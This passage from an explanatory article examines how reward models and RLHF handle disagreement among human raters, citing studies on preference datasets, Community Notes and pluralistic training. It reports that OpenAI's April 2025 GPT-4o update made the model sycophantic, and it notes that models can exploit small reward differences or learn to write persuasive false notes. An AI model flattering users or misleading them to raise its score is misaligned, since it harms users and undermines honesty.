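| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
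| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |

For example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and people would understandably differ over which they wanted.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. Sorting the pairs also took judgment, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A rater with a sensible reason for a choice might also choose differently the next time.

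In the main experiment, the researchers trained reward models on each dataset in two ways, using either the majority's choice for each pair or every rater's label separately. They then tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. A reward model that detected disagreement would give a smaller score gap to pairs that divided raters than to pairs with high agreement. The gaps were similar, even for the models trained on every label.

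One HelpSteer2 model was trained on combined ratings to predict scores from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two responses in a pair was 1.57 points when raters largely agreed, 0.86 when most raters scored the responses equally, and 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. The gap was smaller when few raters had a strong preference, but when raters strongly disagreed, it was almost as large as when they agreed.

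The researchers also tested how well a small gap identifies a split pair, and none of the models beat guessing. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen split pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, which guessing would put at 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2 when trained on majority choices, and 0.438 and 0.489 when trained on every label. Two larger published reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

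*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on combined preferences cannot distinguish unanimity from an even split. That is right when the developer keeps only the majority's choice, but it is too strong for a model trained on every label, because the loss then favours a smaller score gap on a split pair. Such a model still has the difficult task of predicting, from the text alone, how divided people will be about a pair it has never seen. If it has learned what raters usually like, it will probably give a long, formatted answer and a two-line answer different scores, even though length and formatting are the features people most often disagree about.

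*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) later used far more raters. Twenty-five people judged each of 750 responses to 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 judged each of 500 pairs of responses. The scores of six highly ranked reward models correlated substantially less with these judgments on the items that divided people most and on responses of similar quality.

Part of that drop is probably statistical. When ratings of a response split between high and low, their average tends to fall near the middle of the scale, so the averages differ less from one another and any model has less variation to predict. The averages are also less precise when ratings are spread out. The test is good evidence that reward models are less reliable on contested items, but the size of the drop may exaggerate the problem.

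In theory, a reward model can even get a unanimous judgment wrong. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that an optimally trained linear reward model can score response B above response A even when everyone chose A. A linear model adds up weighted features of a response, and the weights that best fit the other comparisons may rank this pair incorrectly.

### Different raters, same leaderboard

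Zhang and colleagues treated MultiPref's four raters alike, but two were ordinary crowdworkers and two were experts who had passed a screening. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) asked how much the labels depend on which group a developer hires.

Each group had only two raters, so it often had no majority. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the 10,461 pairs. Jha therefore based the main comparison on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. A second comparison used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that both its creators and recruited experts had judged.

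| Dataset | Groups | Items | Different verdict | Opposite winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench | Authors and recruited experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

A "different verdict" includes cases where one group chose a winner and the other called it a tie. Both groups' labels still produced the same ranking of the six chatbots in each dataset.

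The rankings hide the disagreement because a chatbot's win rate averages thousands of comparisons, and reversals in its favour cancel many of those against it. Switching groups in MultiPref still moved the chatbots' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two of the chatbots were 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. The chance that at least one chatbot would move was 28% for the six on this leaderboard. With the same shifts and evenly spaced chatbots, it would be 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty.

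The percentages for individual items are uncertain. Pairs on which both groups were unanimous are probably easier than average, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. Across all pairs, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling ties.

Chance could also explain many of the reversals. Suppose both groups came from the same population, and 80% of that population preferred A on every pair. If a share *p* prefers A, two unanimous groups of two will name opposite winners with probability

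2*p*²(1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)²

which is about 11% here. The 9.2% therefore doesn't show on its own that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Regrouping each pair's four raters at random would give a baseline, but Jha doesn't report one.

Random reversals would tend to balance out over a large training dataset, but a consistent difference between the groups would teach the reward model one group's preferences. Jha conjectures that reward models will inherit the disagreement but did not train any.

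### Several acceptable answers, one winner

A forced choice always produces a winner, even if the rater would have been happy with either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by letting people accept as many responses as they liked.

The researchers recruited Malaysians from several ethnic groups and got usable data from 20. The prompts covered subjects on which Malaysians' backgrounds might affect their answers, such as religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three people read three AI-written responses, marked each one acceptable or not, and gave a short reason.

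In 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), more than one response had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three raters accepted it. In those cases, any rule that keeps one winner per prompt would discard an answer that most raters accepted. For example, on a question about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that explained the language's role in national identity. Picking winners also distorted the overall results, since responses in position C won only 14 prompts but had majority support in 73. Ties may have contributed to this gap, because 44 prompts had no single most accepted response.

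People readily accepted responses (625 of 963, or 65%), which makes the 79% less striking. If each rater had accepted each response independently with a 65% chance, at least two of three raters would have accepted a given response 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. The 79% therefore doesn't show that the answers reflected distinct cultural viewpoints. The written reasons are better evidence of that, but the paper presents only a few as illustrations.

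The sample is also small, and Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores every response, so two widely accepted answers could get nearly equal scores if the developer kept all the judgments. But the next stage of training can still make the model strongly favor the answer with the slightly higher score.

### How optimization amplifies a narrow majority

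Suppose 100 people compare two chatbot answers about traffic on a street, and 55 prefer answer A and 45 prefer answer B. A well-fitted Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, subject to a penalty for departing from the original model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give the usual objective:

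average score − λ × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the new model's answers have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the price of moving them. At the best solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(score/λ)

With only two answers, this means that

new odds of A = original odds of A × (55/45)^(1/λ)

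The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A.

| λ | 55–45 split, A originally 50% | 55–45 split, A originally 10% | 90–10 split, A originally 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

With a penalty of 1, a model that was initially equally likely to give either answer gives each one about as often as people prefer it. As the penalty shrinks, the model comes to give the narrow majority's answer almost every time, and at 0.05 users could hardly tell the contested question from one with 90% agreement. With no penalty, the model would always choose A, even if A had won by a single vote. The third column shows that the penalty also keeps the model closer to what it originally tended to say, which may not be what people want.

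Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so an overconfident reward model makes the amplification worse. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, Zhang and colleagues' majority-trained reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 between the two scores. If it gave our 55–45 pair the same gap, a language model trained on its scores with λ = 0.5 would produce answer A 93% of the time instead of 60%.

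Giving nearly everyone the same answer can be reasonable, because it may satisfy more people than varying the answer would. If 55% of people prefer A, 45% prefer B, and everyone cares equally, a chatbot that always gives A satisfies 55% of them, while one that gives A 55% of the time satisfies 50.5% on average (0.55² + 0.45²). But the same 45% then get the answer they like less every time, and nobody sees B. The result also depends heavily on who did the rating. Another group of raters might have split 45–55, and the chatbot would then have given B almost every time.

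Real training differs from the formula because a chatbot can write countless answers and developers stop before reaching the ideal solution. But small score differences still seem to matter. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models often give different scores to equally good answers, and that these differences don't simply average out because a language model can learn to exploit them.

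Chatbots also give very similar answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random across prompts. When the models had to write a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river. This similarity fits the account above but doesn't confirm it, since the models may also have learned from similar text, and the researchers leave the cause open.

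### How much benefit can training lose?

Preferring A doesn't say how much someone would gain from it. Gölz and colleagues ask how far this can reduce the average benefit to users. In their model, each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times the difference in benefit in place of the score difference. A larger β means that people choose the more beneficial answer more reliably. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst case, over all possible populations, of

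best achievable average benefit / average benefit of the trained model

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users may get only half of what they could have had.

If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

To see why, let β be 5 and suppose that one answer, A, gives 20 people in 100 a benefit of 1 and everyone else nothing. Many other answers each give the remaining 80 people a benefit of 0.1 and the first 20 nothing. In a comparison between A and another answer, the 20 almost always choose A, while the 80 choose the other answer only 62% of the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons overall. The other answers also tie with each other, so the labels don't distinguish A from them, however many the developer collects. Yet A's average benefit is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the others' average of 0.08.

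The Bradley–Terry curve causes this loss because it flattens out. The 20 people gain ten times as much from their favourite as the 80 do, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split.

The table compares this limit with the highest possible distortion of RLHF without a KL penalty. In that case RLHF picks the winner of a Borda count.

| β | Chance of choosing a benefit of 1 over 0 | Best guarantee of any method | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
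|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The more reliably people pick the better of two answers, the less their choices reveal about how much better it is. Wavering shows that the difference is small, but people who never waver make the same choice whether the difference is large or small.

The penalty for departing from the original model, which moderated the 55–45 example, can make the worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. A version of their example with β at 10 goes like this:

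1. Nearly everyone gets a benefit of 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. Three people in 10,000 get 1 from B and nothing from the others.
2. Raters see C about 100,000 times as often as A or B, so the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C.
3. Both nearly always lose to C. B does slightly better, because its three supporters always choose it, while the majority's mild liking for A hardly ever makes them choose A over C. The reward model therefore scores B above A.
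4. The original model almost never writes C, and the penalty makes C too costly to learn. The trained model has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B.

The average benefit is then 0.0003 instead of 0.1, more than 300 times lower. If the developer is less even-handed in choosing which answers to compare, the distortion has no upper limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in direct comparisons. It always keeps distortion within the best possible guarantee.

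These are worst cases, and this one needs a very odd set of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when raters compare answers that the original model would typically write. Distortion may also be much lower with real preferences. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group, so its members got about 78% of the benefit they would have got from the best fixed mix for their group. However, choosing between four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer, and Nash learning is not the standard method.

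### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' votes to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in an update it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

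OpenAI says it trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

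Changing only the weight of the votes can change which answer wins. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives a frank answer 2.0 and a flattering one 1.4, while the votes give them 0.2 and 1.0. If votes count half as much as the main signal, the frank answer wins 2.1 to 1.9. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins 2.4 to 2.2.

The episode is good evidence that approval can be a poor guide to what helps people. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode is much weaker evidence about disagreement, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined the votes or whether users were divided about the flattering answers. Most votes probably concerned replies that only one person had seen, so users couldn't split over the same reply as they do over a Reddit comment. The result would have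 been the same or worse if every user had given flattery a thumbs-up.

The account can't isolate the effect of the votes either. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own and calls its explanation an early assessment. Votes for agreeable answers also don't automatically raise the reward for them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives an extremely low score to the few that almost always lose.

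Aggregation clearly played a part in the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users had gone well. OpenAI's trials measure, among other things, total thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A model trained partly on votes will tend to score well on them, so these totals were unlikely to reveal a fault that the votes had caused.

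### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Developers who keep only the majority's choice can reasonably argue that much disagreement is noise and that averaging removes it. In one version of the student-loan example, everyone would really prefer A but each person misreads 30% of the time. The majority of five people is then right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 98% of the time.

There is plenty of evidence that preference labels are noisy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes their signal as weak and noisy, since people often compare two flawed answers that differ only slightly. *SoliReward* (2025) makes a similar point about AI-generated video, where a forced choice between two clips of similar quality can be close to arbitrary. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked AI-written research reports. They agreed 63% of the time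 at first and about 85% after discussion. Some may have deferred to more confident colleagues, but a rise that large suggests that annotators had missed things at first.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models trained on majority labels also predicted individual raters' choices slightly better than models trained on every label. They were correct 66.3% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 64.8%, and 68.3% of the time on HelpSteer2, compared with 67.8%. With 500 test pairs, differences this small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that discarding minority labels made the models worse at this task.

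Noise doesn't seem to explain everything, however. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters took opposite sides on 46% of MultiPref pairs when they judged overall quality, but gave fully consistent answers about harmlessness on 87%. If carelessness were the main cause, we would expect more disagreement about harmlessness too, although many pairs presumably contain nothing harmful and are easy to judge. The paper also reports that 24% of HelpSteer2 responses got both low and high ratings for helpfulness, which seems too many to explain by small slips.

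Recording only the majority's choice can also make a real split look more decisive, especially with a large panel. If 55% of people prefer A, the majority of 25 randomly chosen raters will favour A about 69% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 will do so almost every time. The larger panel gives a more reliable label, but 45% of people still prefer B. Recording the percentage of raters who chose A avoids this problem.

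### How far training still relies on human labels

Contested judgments matter less in mathematics and programming, where developers can often check an answer automatically and reward the model for getting it right, without relying on people's preferences. Wang, He and colleagues write that other areas have no such check and still depend on learned reward models.

The preference labels used to train a reward model don't have to come from people, though. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists human annotators, experts, AI feedback and automatic checks as possible sources. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used an AI model to judge 2,400 answers to legal questions. When three other AI models judged the same answers, 91.7% of the resulting preferences were unchanged and 1.2% reversed. *DeepResearch RewardBench* also took its final labels from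 AI judges and used people to check them. None of these works measures how much human labels contribute to the training of leading commercial chatbots.

AI judges handle contested cases much as reward models do. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that had divided people and on 73.1% of those with high agreement. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should answer or refuse, the judge chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who used its labels would train a model on a consistent refusal policy that the human raters had not agreed on.

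The choice of human raters matters here too, because developers usually test AI judges against people. The three judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. They also reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. High agreement among AI judges may therefore mean only that they have similar tendencies. It can't show whether people would agree with the judges or with one another.

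## Training methods that keep disagreement

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop training from turning a split among raters into a clear win for one side. The table compares four of them.

| Method | Data it needs | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels and spread estimates | Several judgments of each pair, and ideally ratings of single responses | Scores that predict how people split |
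| Bridging rewards | Many ratings by the same people, to estimate their viewpoints | Approval from people who usually disagree |
| Personalized rewards | Each user's own choices or stated preferences | Approval from the person asking |
| Multi-view answers | A list of reasonable views for each prompt | Coverage of those views in one answer |

Two prompts about the street help test them. The first asks whether the council should close the street to cars for good. The large bloc of 60 prefers an answer that recommends closing it, and the small bloc of 40 prefers one that recommends keeping it open. The second asks whether last year's trial closure delayed ambulances. Suppose dispatch records clearly show that it didn't. The large bloc prefers an answer that says there was no delay, and the small bloc prefers one that says there was.

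Both prompts produce the same 60–40 labels, but the first split comes from values and the second from a mistake.

### Soft labels and estimates of spread

A soft label records the share of raters, *q*, who preferred response A. If the reward model gives A a probability *P* of being preferred, the loss is

−*q* ln *P* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *P*)

which equals the usual loss averaged over every rater's label. Soft labels therefore help only developers who would otherwise have kept just the majority's choice.

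Many datasets have only one label per pair, so they don't record how votes were split. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) made up for this by having a language model judge each pair ten times. They turned the votes into a margin of 1 for a 10–0 result, 0.6 for 8–2 and 0 for 5–5, and used a loss that required a wider score gap when the votes were more one-sided. Training still pushed the scores of a contested pair apart, because the original label marked one response as better. When the two scores start equal, the push is only about one and a half times as strong for a unanimous pair as for an evenly split one.

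The correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimated preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on 106 test pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers. It stayed at 0.80 on 44 pairs with one correct answer. Three people made the estimates by guessing how many of ten users would choose each response, so the test, like the training votes, relied on guesses about what a group of people would prefer.

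Soft labels still don't let a Bradley–Terry model distinguish weak preferences from strong disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that give each response an average, *r*, and a spread, *s*. These models assume that opinions of a response follow a bell curve, so that

P(A over B) = Φ((*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ) / √(*s*ᴬ² + *s*ᴮ²))

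where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A 60% preference for A requires the fraction in brackets to be about 0.25. If both spreads are 1, the averages differ by 0.36, and if both are 5, they differ by 1.79.

Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise labels can't show whether opinions of the answers vary more on one topic, such as street closures, than on another, such as recipes. Multiplying every average and every spread by the same positive number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. One unknown multiplier shared by all prompts would be fairly harmless, but raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt.

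The proposed solution is to add two yes-or-no labels to each response, called anchors, which record whether it is better than a low threshold, τ₁, and a high one, τ₂. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the values that Φ converts into the shares of people who say yes. Then

*s* = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *r* = τ₁ + *s* × *z*₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good".

| Response | Call it acceptable | Call it good | Average | Spread |
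|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

A comparison between A and B would end 50–50 and show neither spread. The anchors reveal that opinions of B vary twice as much.

In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges. The researchers compared each automatic score with two thresholds, so each response got a single pair of labels instead of the shares of people shown in the table. The estimated spread may therefore partly measure how much an AI judge's scores vary among similar-looking responses. Asking people the same two questions would test the idea more directly.

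With a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, soft labels did better than majority labels on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%), but worse on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%). Compared with soft labels alone, adding anchors from one AI judge raised accuracy on RewardBench to 80.4% but lowered it slightly on PPE-P, to 58.2%. When the model was trained on HelpSteer3 instead, anchors raised accuracy on both benchmarks. Estimating spread without anchors brought little benefit.

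Fang and colleagues also tried scoring each response by a low point on its bell curve instead of by its average. At the 16th percentile, response A in the table scores about −1 and B about −2. Choosing responses this way led to higher scores from a separate reward model. However, the next stage of training then uses the disagreement preserved by the bell-curve reward model to steer the chatbot away from anything that divides people.

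Neither soft labels nor spread estimates show which of our two splits contains a mistake. Both prompts have a soft label of 0.6. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty λ is 1, it will give the false answer, that ambulances were late, 40% of the time. With λ at 0.1, that falls to 2%, but the model then also recommends closing the street 98% of the time. If the mistaken bloc had been the larger one, lowering the penalty would have made the model repeat its mistake more often.

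### Bridging as a reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training a language model on the kind of agreement that Community Notes looks for. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work like this:

1. Developers train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different kinds of user would rate a note.
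2. The language model drafts a note for a misleading post.
3. The reward model predicts a set of ratings for the draft from users with varied viewpoints.
4. The Community Notes formula turns those ratings into an expected note intercept.
5. The intercept becomes the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of note more likely.

Predicting separate ratings in step 3 keeps the two sides apart until the formula combines them, whereas an ordinary reward model combines them from the start.

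No published test of the complete method appears to exist. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains on preferences inferred from citations. Among systems in use, X's own AI writer is the closest to the complete method. According to Miller and colleagues, one of its two writing models, CN Grok, had extra training on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgment and presentation. Such training can be done without a predicted intercept.

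The writer also uses community feedback in a simpler way. Each model drafts up to three notes, and a classifier trained on past rating tags and note statuses picks the best. This improves the submitted notes without changing how the models write.

### How AI-written notes have done

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compares 31,464 AI notes with about 392,000 human ones from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. On political topics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%.

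Part of the gap comes from what people and AI systems write about. Of the human notes, 17.6% argued that a post was not misleading. X never displays such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Without them, the human rate would be about 11%. AI writers also choose from posts that users have already flagged, which probably improves their chances.

In the field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, AI notes were displayed less often than human notes on the same posts (13% against 18%), partly because they got fewer ratings. But the individual ratings favoured AI notes. Raters in the middle of the viewpoint line scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The study's fitted equation gives the same advantage among left-leaning raters with a factor of −0.5, but an advantage of only 0.01 among right-leaning raters with a factor of 0.5.

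The researchers did not train this AI writer on ratings. They used general-purpose models and asked them for sources from across the political spectrum. A bridging reward would therefore have to do better than careful prompting, and nobody has yet shown how much better it would do.

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. The R Street Institute found this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. For example, one AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from under a post that was only making a joke.

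Since February 2026, X has also used its Grok model to draft some notes and rewrite them in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The revisions generally raised the notes' helpfulness scores, most of all when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. The notes still reached Helpful status less often than notes written only by people or only by AI. However, they had few ratings and mostly covered posts with no other notes, so the lower rate doesn't mean the suggestions made them worse.

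### Bland answers and blocked facts

An intercept reward could easily favour evasion. Suppose the reward model simulates ten raters from each bloc for the ambulance question. With the simplified arithmetic from earlier sections, the reward is roughly the average of the two blocs' predicted ratings minus 0.4.

| Answer | Large bloc | Small bloc | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances were not delayed | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
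| Ambulances were delayed | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Reports differ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Not delayed, with response times and a link to the records | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The plain true answer and the false one get the same reward, and the evasive answer gets more than either. The best reply to this objection, shown in the last row, is that whether people reject a fact depends on how it is presented, so a model that learned to cite convincing evidence could get a higher reward than one that learned to be vague. That depends on the small bloc being open to persuasion. If its rating of the last answer were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the reward would be 0.15 and the evasive answer would score highest.

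Li and colleagues expect that a simple version of their method would settle on a "bland" and "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest an extra reward for notes with a new style, framing or line of research. This would encourage variety, but a note with a new framing can still lack substance. Human writers are the other safeguard against blandness, but they now write a smaller share of the notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

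The opposite danger is a false note that persuades both sides. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to raise its helpfulness score might learn to write such notes. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate, which suggests that agreement across viewpoints has been a fairly good guide to accuracy on that subject. But people wrote those notes, so the figure may not hold for notes written by a model trained to raise the score.

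Committed opponents can also block notes that most raters like. *Needs More Ratings* cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters suppressed the helpful notes they targeted. Even weak support can lower a note's score. X's penalty on intercepts, as now scaled, works like about nine extra raters who each gave zero. A note whose 20 ratings average 0.60 above what the model expected from those raters scores 12/28.97, or 0.41. Adding three supporters whose ratings are each only 0.20 above expectation lowers the score to 12.6/31.97, or 0.39, below the 0.40 needed for display.

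A training reward can avoid some of these problems. Developers could have the same number of simulated raters score every draft. Nobody could organise those raters against a particular draft, although past campaigns may have affected the ratings used to train them. Developers could also check drafts for accuracy first and use the intercept only to choose among those that pass. For the ambulance question, this check would remove the false answer, and the evasive one too if it covers omissions.

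On the policy question, a bridging reward would probably favour an answer that explains the trade-offs or recommends a weekend trial. That suits a note meant for everyone, but it would give little help to a resident who wants the strongest case for closing the street.

### Personalized rewards

Another option is to give different people different answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that combined preferences describe an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a single model will serve one group badly. The paper points out that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style will get a poor answer on all three.

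The paper lists several ways to personalize a model, including putting a user's preferences in the prompt, training a small add-on for each user, and splitting the reward into two parts:

reward for one user = shared part + *w* × personal part

The shared part covers qualities that everyone needs, and *w* controls how much the user's own taste counts.

As evidence, the paper cites gains of 15–30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing a headline in a particular author's style. These gains show that a model can learn personal habits, but not that it can handle political disagreement well.

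Individual raters also provide little data. PRISM, a public dataset of preferences about chatbot answers, has a stable identifier for each rater. *PEBS* (2026) used 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 PRISM participants, or about 19 each. It adjusts a shared reward model to each rater using shrinkage, which pulls estimates based on few labels towards the average. This makes a dissenter with few labels look like everyone else, as happens with new raters in Community Notes.

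For the policy prompt, personalization could give all 100 people the recommendation they prefer, while a single answer could satisfy at most 60. But with personalization, neither bloc would hear the other's case.

The ambulance question shows a worse problem. Suppose the shared part gives the true answer 2 points and the false one 0, while the personal part for someone in the small bloc gives the true answer 0 and the false one 1.5. The true answer wins 2 to 1.5 when *w* is 1, but the false answer wins 3 to 2 when *w* is 2, so the chatbot gives this person the false answer she already believes.

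The paper acknowledges that personalization could create filter bubbles, fix people in their current values and make manipulation easier. It proposes "bounded personalization", which adapts to the user within safety limits that apply to everyone. A wrong claim about ambulances might not break any safety rule, though, so the limits would have to cover accuracy too. Developers could let personalization affect length, tone and examples but keep its influence too small to outweigh a clear difference in accuracy. Someone who distrusts the council could then get a link to the raw dispatch times, and someone in a hurry could get a one-sentence answer.

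### Several views in one answer

A chatbot can also describe the disagreement to everyone. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to do it without a special prompt. They started from a dataset of social situations with several perspectives on each, then used the following procedure:

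1. The model lists the perspectives it can find on a question and writes a summary of them.
2. A second model measures how similar each listed perspective is to each one in the dataset.
3. A matching rule pairs them one to one, so two wordings of the same view can't both earn credit.
4. The answer earns up to 1.5 points for the share of the dataset's views it covers, up to 0.3 for avoiding repetition, and up to 0.2 for format.
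5. Training makes answers more likely if they score above others to the same question.

Without the small reward for avoiding repetition, answers to five-view questions repeated themselves more and grew longer during training, while their coverage score was about the same (53.9, compared with 54.6 with the reward). When this reward counted as much as coverage, the coverage score fell to 43.7.

The table compares a trained 8-billion-parameter model, the same model with only a prompt asking for several perspectives, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with such a prompt.

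| Model | Coverage on the study's own test | Coverage on an outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| 8B model, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped the small model on both tests. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on the first didn't carry over to the outside benchmark, so some of that lead probably came from learning what counts as a perspective in this dataset. An AI model generated the dataset's perspectives, and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may favour the values of majority groups. A response would get no credit for including a view that the AI model left out if the reviewers didn't notice it was missing.

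This method suits the policy prompt best of the four. A good answer could give the separate cases for closing the street, keeping it open, trying a weekend closure and admitting only residents, along with what each depends on. The basic reward doesn't record how many people hold each view, so a position with 2% support can get as much space as one with 50%.

On the ambulance question, if the dataset lists "the closure delayed ambulances" as a perspective, the model earns credit for presenting that false claim as one reasonable view among others. An Overton window contains the views people find acceptable, which may include false claims that are popular and exclude true ones that aren't.

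### When one view is a mistake

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish covering a range of views from two aims often confused with it: following a perspective the user specifies, and matching how common each view is in a population. A chatbot that matched the spread of opinion on our ambulance question would give the false answer 40% of the time, and critics can fairly object that this treats an error as a viewpoint.

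Defenders of matching can reply that it is meant for questions about opinion. If a councillor asks what residents believe, "about 40% think ambulances were delayed" is true and useful. Even then, a correct total can hide errors about groups, as the survey's example shows. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group favour an option. A model that reversed the two groups' figures would still report the correct total of 50%.

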